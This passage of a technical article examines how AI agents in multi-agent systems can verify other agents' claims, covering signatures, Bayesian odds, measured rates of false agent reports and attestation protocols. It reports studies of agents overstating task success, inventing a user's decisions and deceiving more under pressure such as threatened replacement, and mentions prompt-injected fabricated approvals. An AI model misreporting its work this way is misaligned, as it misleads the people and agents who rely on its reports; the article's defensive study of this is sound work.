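# Verifying claims made by untrusted AI agents in multi-agent systems

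## The receiver's problem: one report, several signals

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools) divide a task and send one another messages. Many of these messages claim that something happened, for example that a file now exists, a customer agreed, or a test suite passed. The agent that makes such a claim is the *sender*, and the agent that must decide whether to act on it is the *receiver*. The receiver rarely saw the event, so it must rely on the sender's statement and whatever else it can find out.

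*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, gives the example of a payments agent that another agent asks to refund $120 on order 81. The request comes with three claims: a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, the refund tests passed, and the sender fetched the order from a particular web address. Ordinarily, the payments agent has only the sender's word for each claim, so it would issue the refund even if Alice had approved nothing.

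### What a signature settles

The natural first step is to check who is asking. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, an agent can publish a signed card that describes its skills. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it names.

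A valid signature shows that a message came from someone who holds the key and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that Alice approved the refund, because an agent can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Ghosh makes the same point about encrypted connections, mutual certificates and signed web requests, which identify the sender but don't show that the sender is telling the truth. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing transactions between agents, makes a similar distinction for payments. Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes attest to an agent's identity and the user's authorization, but a payment rail executes the transfer whether or not anyone delivered the service.

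Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten agent runtimes, the software that executes agents. By their reading, none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. So even if Alice clicked "approve" and the sender forwarded her approval, the payments agent could not tell whether she had given it.

Signing a whole log does not solve the problem either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's log is signed and each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the entry before it, so that later edits can be detected. The log passes every check, but it lists three external emails with attachments, while a gateway's record shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the shared account, so the verdict for that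 email is "undecidable". For a different email, the claim stands because three separately written logs, from the agent, the server and the gateway, agree on the recipient and the hash, and the server also recorded the user's approval.

Authentication is still useful because the receiver needs a stable identity to connect today's report to the sender's earlier ones. A sender's history is one of the few things a receiver can often get with little effort.

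### Error, manipulation and intent

An *untrusted agent* is one whose reports may be false for any reason, not necessarily because it lies. The simplest reason is error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The tests had passed, but the agent had pushed to the main repository. The pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy, so it had not been updated.

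The second cause is manipulation by a third party. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and an agent that reads the text follows them. That agent may then pass on a fabricated approval without any aim of its own. The third cause is deliberate deception by the sender or whoever controls it.

For the decision about a single refund, the receiver often need not know which of these it faces. Probability theory had this result long before software. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devoted a chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) to testimony, and there he considered a witness who may be mistaken, may deceive, or both. The chance that the attested fact is false turns out to depend on the *sum* of two probabilities: that the witness is honest but mistaken, and that the witness is deceitful but not mistaken.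 How the total divides between them drops out. (In Laplace's two-colour example, a witness who is both mistaken and deceitful ends up telling the truth by accident.)

The receiver can ignore the cause of a false report only if the cause doesn't affect which false claims are likely. Suppose an urn holds a thousand numbers, someone draws one, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces number 79. If a deceitful witness has no reason to prefer one wrong number to another, the announcement is true with probability 90%. If the witness has a stake in 79, and would name it in one deception out of nine, Laplace puts the probability at 9/120, or 7.5%. The witness deceives equally often in both cases, but the stake makes 79 a more likely lie. Similarly, a hallucinated approval could name any person and any amount, whereas an injected one will name the amount the attacker wants to get past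 the payments agent.

### Signals and their error rates

The sender's statement about what happened is the *primary report*. A *secondary signal* is any other evidence about whether the report is true, such as a log, another agent's report, a detector's output or the sender's past record. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) model such signals as a detector that raises an alarm with some probability. They point out that the same mathematics applies whether the detector is a technology the receiver runs or a tendency of the sender to give itself away.

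A secondary signal has to be relevant to the specific claim being checked. In the coding agent's case, the 225 passing tests were good evidence for "the tests passed" but very poor evidence for "Done". Likewise, proof that the refund tests ran doesn't show that Alice gave her approval, so the payments agent has to assess each assertion separately.

Three numbers describe the situation. The *base rate*, p, is the share of reports that are false before the receiver makes any check. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of false reports that a check flags. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of true reports that the check wrongly flags. Each report then falls into one of four cells:

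| | Check raises an alarm | Check gives a clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Report is false** | detection (rate d) | miss (rate 1 − d) |
| **Report is true** | false alarm (rate f) | correct clear (rate 1 − f) |

The base rate p is the share of false reports among those the receiver gets, so it already includes the evidence the report itself provides. Pawlick and colleagues separate the two steps, with the receiver updating first on the message and then on the detector's output. If a sender transmits the same message whatever the truth, the first update changes nothing. For an agent that writes "the tests passed" after every run, p is just the share of runs in which the tests failed.

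The value of p also isn't fixed for a given sender. In another of Laplace's examples, an urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that the ball drawn was white. Of every 1,008 such announcements, 999 are false. An agent that is generally reliable can therefore be wrong most of the time when it reports something rare.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

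Let F stand for "the report is false", T for "the report is true", and s for a signal, such as an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once the receiver has seen the signal:

P(F | s) = P(s | F) × P(F) / P(s)

P(T | s) = P(s | T) × P(T) / P(s)

Statisticians call P(s | F) a likelihood; in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, it expresses how far "the hypothesis predicts the data". Dividing the first line by the second removes P(s), which is usually the awkward term:

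P(F | s) / P(T | s) = [P(F) / P(T)] × [P(s | F) / P(s | T)]

The left side is the *posterior odds* that the report is false. The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, p / (1 − p). The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the report is false than if it is true. The likelihood ratio is d / f for an alarm and (1 − d) / (1 − f) for a clear.

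A further signal adds a further factor, but strictly the new factor must take account of the signals already seen: it is P(s₂ | F, s₁) / P(s₂ | T, s₁). It simplifies to P(s₂ | F) / P(s₂ | T) when the signals are *conditionally independent*, which means that once it is fixed whether the report is true, one signal tells nothing more about the other. Under that condition,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2

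and so on for as many signals as the receiver has. Laplace has a case that fits the formula. Two witnesses with veracities of 9/10 and 7/10 agree on which of two equally likely numbers came up, and they have no "secret agreement". The odds that they are right are 1 × (9/1) × (7/3) = 21 to 1, which matches his answer of 21/22.

Suppose that 10% of the approval claims the payments agent receives are false, and that it has two checkers, each of which flags 90% of false claims (d = 0.9) and 10% of true ones (f = 0.1). The prior odds that a claim is false are 1 to 9. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a clear has one of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. One alarm therefore brings the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Out of 1,000 claims, the first checker flags 90 of the 100 false ones but also 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its alarms are wrong.

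With both checkers at work, the 1,000 claims divide as follows:

| Result of the two checks | False claims | True claims | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| One alarm, one clear | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| Two clears | 1 | 729 | about 0.14% |

In the middle row, the receiver ends up exactly where it started, because the factors 9 and 1/9 cancel. This happens only when d and f add up to 1, as they do in this example, and real checkers usually don't meet that condition.

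In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) had a language model inspect 1,000 synthetic messages. It flagged 419 of the 500 attacks and 57 of the 500 benign messages, so d = 0.838 and f = 0.114. These values are close to the worked example, though the match is loose because the attacks included injections and data theft as well as false statements. Yang and colleagues' detector, measured claim by claim, caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful ones. At a base rate of 10%, an alarm from the first checker would raise the probability of falsehood to about 45%, and an alarm from the second would raise it to about 81%. Nearly all of this difference comes from f, since the two detection rates are similar.

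### What the example assumes

The calculation takes d and f as known, but a receiver can only estimate them from past cases whose truth someone established, and the estimates hold only for cases of that kind. Gosmar and Dahl's inspector caught all 180 of the attacks they classed as easy and 93 of the 135 they classed as hard. A receiver that uses the average of 0.838 will trust a clear too much when most of the false reports it gets are well made.

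The calculation also assumes that the two checkers are conditionally independent, and the 0.14% figure depends on this assumption. If the second checker were a copy of the first, its report would add no information. The probability of falsehood would then be about 1.2% after two clears, instead of 0.14%, and 50% after two alarms, instead of 90%. A receiver that counts other agents' reports can make the same mistake, since several may be repeating one source. For this reason, *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents that pool evidence, recommends separating first-hand evidence from repeated relaying.

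Finally, the sender in the example does not adapt. A sender that learns what sets off an alarm can reword its false reports until they pass. This lowers d, but the receiver still uses 0.9 in its calculations.

There are four main views on where a receiver's justified belief should come from. The first is to trust attested records of the event, which a party other than the sender wrote and signed, so that the sender cannot fabricate evidence for its own claim. The second is to combine reports from many agents, on the grounds that even mediocre signals add up to a strong one if enough of them are independent. The third is to score each report with a detector with measured d and f, which works even when nobody else saw the event. The fourth is to start from the base rate and aim to make false reports unprofitable through deposits, penalties or loss of reputation, so that fewer senders make them.

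## How often agents' reports are false

The 10% base rate in the worked example was invented. Measured rates of false reports by agents range from 0.1% to 76%. Much of this range comes from researchers using different denominators. One group counted unfaithful reports among all reports, another counted serious cases among whole coding sessions, and a third looked only at failed tasks, where any claim of success is false by definition.

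### A survey of coding agents' reports

The survey by Yang and colleagues comes closest to measuring a base rate directly. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 6,000 logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, and took one complete work report from each session that had one. They dropped 32 reports that were out of scope or could not be classified, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second author verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

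A claim is labelled "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they establish, so an unfaithful claim isn't necessarily false. In one case from the same study, an agent was trying to find out why an audio player was silent. An earlier assessment had suggested that one component might not be passing on the sound, and the agent's final report stated as fact that it wasn't. That may have been true, but nothing the agent had observed singled out that component. The annotators did allow some inference. When an agent reported that an installation had created a certain file, they accepted this as a normal effect of a successful installation, although the agent never looked for the file afterwards.

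So the share of reports with an outright falsehood is some unknown part of the 37.24%. The survey may also have missed falsehoods, because annotators left claims unresolved when the evidence was unavailable, and unresolved claims don't count as unfaithful. Yang and colleagues say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole dataset. The dataset is also selective, because the developers in it chose to publish their logs, and sessions whose output they abandoned may have left none.

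A receiver often relies on a single claim, and the rate per claim is lower than the rate per report. Yang and colleagues tested their detector on 2,356 of the annotated claims, and the detector's published error rates imply that 484 of them, or 20.5%, were unfaithful.

### What the unfaithful claims were about

To find out what kinds of claim agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases. They started with 1,221 annotations that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had classed as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept only cases where the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was false or corrected it. This left 395 claims, and the records were good enough to classify 339 of them.

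| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in client and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next start. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory held ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented a possible cause of the silent audio as an established one. |
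| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the older version. |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.)

In 110 of the claims in the largest category, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour under a condition the code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In many of these cases the agent had made the edit or passed the test it mentioned, like the agent that reported "Done" after its 225 passing tests.

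The 69.3% figure covers only falsehoods that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Overstated success is probably over-represented among these, because a user who tries the plugin finds out at once that it hangs, while a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for longer.

Resolving a case took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer, with one in ten exceeding 32 minutes of recorded time. The recorded time excludes the gaps between an agent's output and the user's next message, so it omits most of the time people spent reading and checking.

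### Other counts of similar sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, which included SWE-chat. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 22.58% of these involved inaccurate self-reporting. This figure is a share of objections, so it excludes false reports that no developer noticed and doesn't measure how many reports were true.

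They also found that this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as complaints per user turn fell. When they analysed editor-based and command-line agents separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share is higher for command-line agents (26.66%, against 20.36% for editor-based agents), and they account for more of the later sessions, so the changing mix could explain part of the trend.

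The rate is much lower under a much stricter definition. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for "overselling", where an agent's messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. A language-model judge found severe overselling, meaning that the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions.

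In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved the choices in a file as the user's decisions. Transluce contrasts this with an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" when the link was on a page it could not see without logging in. That counts as overselling, but not as severe. Yang and colleagues' 37% and Transluce's 1.8% are compatible because a claim like this could count towards the first figure but not the second. A receiver has to decide which kind of falsehood would harm it. The payments agent, for example, loses $120 on a false approval whether or not the sender's conduct was flagrant.

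### Claims nobody could check and claims nobody did check

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied reports from one agent to another, whereas in the coding studies a person reads the report. In its simulation, several agents each run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and each agent's score is its own profit. They can send one another emails, money and goods. The simulator logs every event, so once a language model has picked out the factual claims in an email, a program can check most of them against the log.

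The dataset contains 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 different models. False factual claims appeared in about 8% of all emails, and in closer to a quarter of the 877 emails that made a factual claim. Most of the false claims (84.5%) were about past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of goods.

Agents could look up past payments but not past transfers of goods. A banking tool lists an account's recent transactions, so the sender could have checked all 137 false payment claims before making them. In 73% of these cases, the sender had read the ledger within the preceding simulated day and still made the false claim. The inventory tools show current stock but keep no history of transfers, so no tool could settle any of the 70 false transfer claims. Anyone comparing stock levels before and after could have cleanly inferred the answer in only four of those cases.

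False payment claims and false transfer claims call for different remedies. A receiver can catch a false payment claim by obtaining the ledger entry. It cannot check a transfer claim, because the system keeps no record of transfers. Someone would have to change the system to record them before the transfer in question. The sender still has no excuse, since it took part in the supposed transfer and could have kept notes. Li and colleagues cannot tell whether the sender had lost track of its own actions or was misrepresenting them.

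Claims in this data were not more accurate when the sender had looked something up first. Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that a tool could settle, only 15.5% came directly after a check of every such claim. Claims that followed a relevant check were false 44.1% of the time, against 29.1% for the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Li and colleagues adjusted for the type of claim and the model, and agents may look things up more when the situation is confusing. Still, a receiver should ask for the ledger entry itself, because a log showing that the sender opened the ledger is very weak evidence that its claim is true.

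Most of the false claims don't look like planned lies. Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 131 of the emails with false claims, and their main judge model found no explicit intention to mislead in any of them. Two other judge models, which flagged slightly different sets of emails, found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. These counts are lower bounds because summaries can omit much of the reasoning.

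*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a very small set of claims that anyone could have checked. On a live platform called AITRAP, a coordinating agent announces to the other agents that it has fixed defects. Ten of its announcements said it had changed a particular file. Lei and Lei checked those files and found the promised code in six of the ten.

This sample is too small to establish a rate, since the 95% interval for the share of failures runs from about 17% to 69%. The four failures are also less serious than a missing fix. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file of the same name in another directory. In the fourth, the code was within the area the authors searched, and they could not reproduce their own verdict. Another test required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement, which is odd because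 an honest agent would make the change before announcing it. The authors did the checking themselves, and one of them operates the announcing agent. The case still illustrates that an agent can be wrong about *where* it did something, which matters to any receiver that follows its directions.

### Spontaneous and induced deception

Unlike these studies, *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied the sender's reasons to misreport, using 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task have the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contains only routine instructions, while the induced version adds one of four conditions: pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to go undetected, or a conflict between goals. The agent can see the relevant facts in every task. For example, if a tool reports that a file does not exist and the agent claims to have downloaded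 it, a language-model judge marks the claim as deceptive. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 test cases.

Averaged over nine recent models, the results were as follows:

| Type of task | Neutral: mean | Neutral: lowest and highest model | Induced: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 9.8% | 2.2% and 23.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 1.6% and 22.2% | 37.3% |
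| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 1.5% and 58.3% | 87.0% |

The neutral column can be read as spontaneous deception, but not as a rate for ordinary work, because Xu and colleagues deliberately made tools fail in some tasks, which gave the agent something to conceal. The neutral rate also does not reliably predict the induced rate. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 rose from 3.09% under neutral conditions to 99.64% when induced, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 1.50% to 47.81%. A receiver that had audited both models only under neutral conditions would have thought them about equally honest.

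Adding more inducements does not always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues combined all four conditions for Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell to 19.3%, from 58.7% with an incentive alone, and it refused the task much more often. They suggest that the combination made the invitation to deceive too obvious. They tested only one model and one order, so this may not hold in general.

### From failure rates to a base rate

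Some studies compare an agent's claim of completion with a programmatic check of the outcome. This avoids most of the judgement calls about what counts as unfaithful, but the percentages are easy to misread. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (35.6% of failures), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In 753 it admitted failure or handed over, and in 361 its message was ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and a manual check of 200 agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases.

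On AppWorld, a benchmark built around personal apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. Advani excluded two agent designs that always record "success".

These are shares of *failures*, whereas a receiver sees a claim of success and wants to know how likely it is to be false. Let q be the share of tasks that fail, and c the share of failures in which the agent claims success anyway. If the agent also claims success whenever it succeeds, the base rate for its success claims is

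p = qc / (qc + 1 − q)

For tau2-bench, q is 17.5% and c is 35.6%, so p is about 7%. If the ambiguous messages also count as claims of success, p rises to nearly 11%. By domain, p is about 11% for airline tasks, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer can inspect the state independently, and Advani suggests that this discourages false claims. But there is only one such domain, with 15 false claims, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

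A receiver can't simply adopt a published rate, because p depends on how often the agents fail at their tasks. Suppose the same agents, with the same tendency to claim success after a failure, move to harder tasks where half of their attempts fail. By the formula, p rises from 7% to 26%. An alarm from the earlier checker, with its likelihood ratio of 9, would then mean a 76% chance that the report is false, up from 40% on the original tasks.

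The published rates give the payments agent a reason not to start from a base rate near zero, but none of them measures how often an agent invents a customer's approval. To estimate that, the payments agent would have to audit a random sample of the claims it receives, separately for each type of claim. Even 100 audits would give only a rough estimate. If 20 of the 100 claims turned out false, the 95% interval for p would run from about 13% to 29%. An audit also works only for claims that leave a trace. Li and colleagues could count the false transfer claims because they had the simulator's log, which a receiver inside the simulation never sees.

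## Accepting only evidence the sender could not have written

The strictest of the four views is that a receiver should count a claim as proven only when a party other than the sender recorded the event. Under this view, a payments agent would not treat Alice's approval as a fact until it had seen a record of it that the sender could not have written.

A checker that reads messages and catches 90% of the false ones still misses one in ten. If it relies on an outside record instead, the chance of a miss depends mainly on who can write to the log. If only an independent test runner can record a pass, a failed run will almost never have such a record. The record's likelihood ratio in the odds formula is then close to zero, so a single record outweighs almost any base rate. It makes little difference whether the sender is mistaken, prompt-injected or dishonest, or whether it knows about the check,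 because it cannot write the record in any of these cases.

Most agent logs don't meet this standard. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that commercial monitoring tools collect traces from inside the agent's process or from its operator's infrastructure, so the code that misbehaved may also have written the record of its actions. Older institutions avoided this problem by having someone else keep the record. Mesopotamian contracts from around 3000 BCE carried the seals of named witnesses, and notaries and court reporters do similar work today.

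Two ideas from computer security apply this principle to software. The first is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. A programmer attaches a machine-checkable proof that a program is safe, and the user runs a small checker instead of trusting the programmer. The second is the transparency log, which engineers first built to make website certificates public. Its operator can add entries but can't alter an old one without creating a mismatch others can detect. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) combines the two. Each message carries log records as evidence instead of a logical proof, so the evidence is only as reliable as whoever wrote the records.

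### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

PCM takes the keys away from the agent. A separate service, the *attesting signer*, holds every signing key and keeps the log. The agent can send it requests but can't read its keys or write to its log. A message then comes about as follows:

1. Before each tool call, the agent asks the signer, which applies the operator's policy. The signer may allow the call, flag it, deny it or hold it until a person answers, and it records the decision and any answer.
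2. If the agent runs the call itself and reports the result, the signer marks the record T1. If an independent *executor* runs the call and reports the result over its own authenticated connection, the signer marks it T2.
3. At intervals, the signer signs a *checkpoint*, which gives the number of records in the log and a single hash computed from all of them.
4. To send a message, the agent attaches the records that support each claim and asks the signer to sign the whole. The signer signs only in the name of the agent that asked, and it adds the time and a one-time number itself.
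5. The receiver checks the signature and the records against public keys it already trusts, without contacting anyone.

The single hash in a checkpoint is the root of a *Merkle tree*. Every record has a hash, and the signer combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, repeating this until one is left. To show that a record is in the log, the sender supplies an *inclusion proof*, which lists the neighbouring hash at each level, and the receiver uses it to recompute the root. The proof needs at most four hashes for a log of nine records and 20 for a log of a million. If anyone changes a single character of the record, the receiver gets a different root.

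An inclusion proof shows only that a record is in the log. An agent's own report that its tests passed can have a valid inclusion proof and still be false. This is why records also carry a T1 or T2 mark, which the signer sets according to who reported the result. An agent can't change its mark by writing "T2" in its report.

The log stores the arguments of each call, such as an amount or an order number, only as a keyed hash. To prove what one call did, the sender can reveal that call's arguments and the random value used in the hash, and the receiver can check that they match the logged hash. The arguments of the sender's other calls stay private.

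The receiver gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- *Proven* means that the evidence checks out and a record from someone other than the agent states what the claim states.
- *Unproven* means that there is no evidence, that the evidence is only the agent's own report, or that it shows less than the claim does, such as an attempt to connect when the claim is that the agent connected.
- *Failed* means that the claim is malformed, that the evidence doesn't check out, or that no record in it supports the claim.

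The receiver rejects the whole message if any claim in it fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven part as the sender's word. With only two verdicts, an honest sender with no record would look the same as a forger.

### The refund request

In Ghosh's worked example, Alice has approved a *grant*, a signed permission that lets the sender request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. The sender asks for $120 and claims that Alice approved.

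A record of Alice's approval doesn't by itself prove what she approved, because agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and cite her approval. PCM therefore requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the request she answered, and the decision that identifies the tool. The receiver also checks that the approval either issued the grant that comes with the message or was for exactly the same tool and arguments as the current request. In the example, Alice's approval issued the grant and $120 is within its limit, so the claim is proven.

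The payments agent rejects the message if the sender asks for $500 under the same grant or if someone has altered the hash of a record. If the sender also claims without evidence that the refund tests passed, the verdict drops to accept-unproven. The payments agent can require in advance proven tests for refunds, and in a strict mode it will then reject any request without them.

To prove the claim about the tests, the sender would need a T2 record of the exact command. PCM rules out commands such as `pytest || true`, which report success whether or not the tests pass. To prove that it fetched the order from a particular web address, the sender would need a T2 record of a successful fetch or a network monitor's record of a connection to that host.

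### How PCM did on false and honest messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web fetches, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies in 16 classes, including invented events, edited records, replayed messages and widened grants. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from a verifier.

| Messages | Accept | Accept-unproven | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
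| 712 lies | 10 (1.4%) | 76 | 626 |
| 83 honest messages | 69 | 12 | 2 |
| 35 true messages with unusual encodings | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| 60 honest messages with the evidence removed | 0 | 60 | 0 |

All ten accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five of them, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender wrote a file twice and cited the first version. PCM accepted every lie in the benchmark that cited a genuine record of something later undone, so the 1.4% only reflects the share of the benchmark that Ghosh gave to this kind of lie. If half of the false claims a receiver gets are of this kind, PCM will miss about half of them.

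Ghosh also modelled what six deployed protocols let a receiver check, and the models accepted between 504 and 712 of the same lies. A2A with signed agent cards accepted all 712, since the card only identifies the sender. AP2, a payments protocol with signed mandates that state what a user authorised, accepted the fewest. Its mandates caught most lies about authority but don't cover tests, hosts or files. A receiver that combined AP2's mandates, SCITT's receipts (which show that a statement is in a transparency log) and signed web requests with replay protection would still accept 365 lies, or 51.3%. These comparisons show a gap in what agents can verify today, but they are little evidence of the other protocols' quality, because a payment mandate, for example, isn't designed to prove that tests passed. Ghosh built the models from specifications instead of running the software, and added them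 after seeing PCM's results.

Ghosh also used the benchmark to revise PCM. In the first run, an earlier version accepted 23 of 687 lies (3.3%), and 13 of these were unrelated to staleness. In six, the sender cited an approval of a smaller or different request, such as $5 for a $50 refund. In seven, the specification's rules for interpreting a numeric web address differed from those of the computer that made the connection, so the sender could "prove" contact with an address it had never reached. Ghosh fixed both problems, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again. The 3.3% is probably the better guide to how PCM would handle tricks its designer hasn't thought of, although Ghosh also invented the lies in the first run.

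The false-alarm rate on the 83 honest messages depends on how the receiver treats "accept-unproven". If it acts on those messages, only the two rejections are false alarms, so f is 2.4% and d is 87.9%. If it refuses them, d rises to 98.6% and f to 16.9%. The two rejected messages cited web fetches that returned "page not found". The sender had reached the host, as it claimed, but the executor had recorded the call as an error. The 12 unproven messages cited a real approval but didn't ask the verifier to check that it covered the request. All these figures are rough because the sample is small. The 95% interval for the 2.4% runs from about 0.7% to 8.4%. Senders with odd formatting did much worse. For example, PCM rejected true messages that wrote an amount as 12000.0 instead of 12000.

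If 10% of messages were false, with this mix of lies, an accepted message would be false about 0.2% of the time and a rejected one about 80%. A message that PCM marks unproven would be false about 8% of the time, close to the base rate, so that verdict gives the receiver little information. The clearest example is the 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report. PCM marked all of them unproven, though half were true and half were lies. For such claims, the receiver must either refuse to act or look for another kind of evidence.

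Ghosh designed the protocol, built the benchmark and chose the classes of lie, and nobody appears to have published an independent test. Ghosh set four pass marks before the first run, in a note without a public timestamp, and reports that PCM missed two of them. PCM was supposed to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, but it proved 76 of 78. PCM adds little delay. An honest sender waits about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest records, and the receiver takes about a millisecond to verify a message.

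### Signed tool receipts

PCM needs a signer, executors and receivers that all follow the protocol. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes NabaOS, a lighter system for users who trust the runtime, the software that runs their agent, and doubt only the language model. The runtime runs every tool at the model's request and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as who sent an email. It signs the receipt with an HMAC, a keyed hash that requires a secret the model never sees.

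The model then writes its answer and labels each claim with its basis, such as direct tool output, inference, an outside source or no evidence. Basu takes these categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. The runtime compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the runtime flags the claim. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it made up the call.

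The signature formula covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time, although Basu states that changing the result count would also invalidate the signature. A checker would therefore need the original output to confirm the count. This hardly matters while the runtime keeps the receipts itself, but it would if they were sent to another agent.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios, 1,200 of them with an injected error. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Detection ranged from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented sources. The six error types are equally common in the benchmark, so their average detection rate should equal the overall 91%, but it is 87%, and Basu doesn't explain the difference. This discrepancy would change a receiver's conclusions very little.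 A bigger concern is that most of the injected errors contradict something that a receipt records, such as a count or a name, and Basu accepts that real errors may be subtler.

Receipts of this kind suit a single user better than two agents that distrust each other. Anyone who can check an HMAC has the key needed to forge one, and the sender's side holds that key. Figuera notes that such receipts can't defend against a compromised operator. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that the agent called signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and posts it to a public log. A bank, for example, would sign the record of a transfer, so neither the agent nor its operator could forge one. Sello adds about 0.45 milliseconds of computation per call, but services have little reason to adopt it, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

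The zero-knowledge proofs in Basu's title let one party convince another that a computation ran correctly without revealing private inputs such as a model's weights. Basu objects that these proofs take minutes per query, need specialised hardware and, most importantly, don't show that a model's output is true. A model can run correctly and still hallucinate an approval, and the proof of that run would be valid.

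The objection that proofs take too much computing time is getting weaker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that needs about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or two and a half minutes for a 500-token answer. It also lists a vendor's claim, not peer-reviewed, of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, one of the systems Basu criticises, but part of the gain comes from a faster processor, and *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge.

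Proving that a model produced a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true, however little computation the proof takes. But a proof can establish a claim that is itself about a computation. If an agent claims that a program gives a certain output on a certain input, a proof of the program's run would establish the claim, and the receiver wouldn't need to trust a signer.

### Who controls the signer

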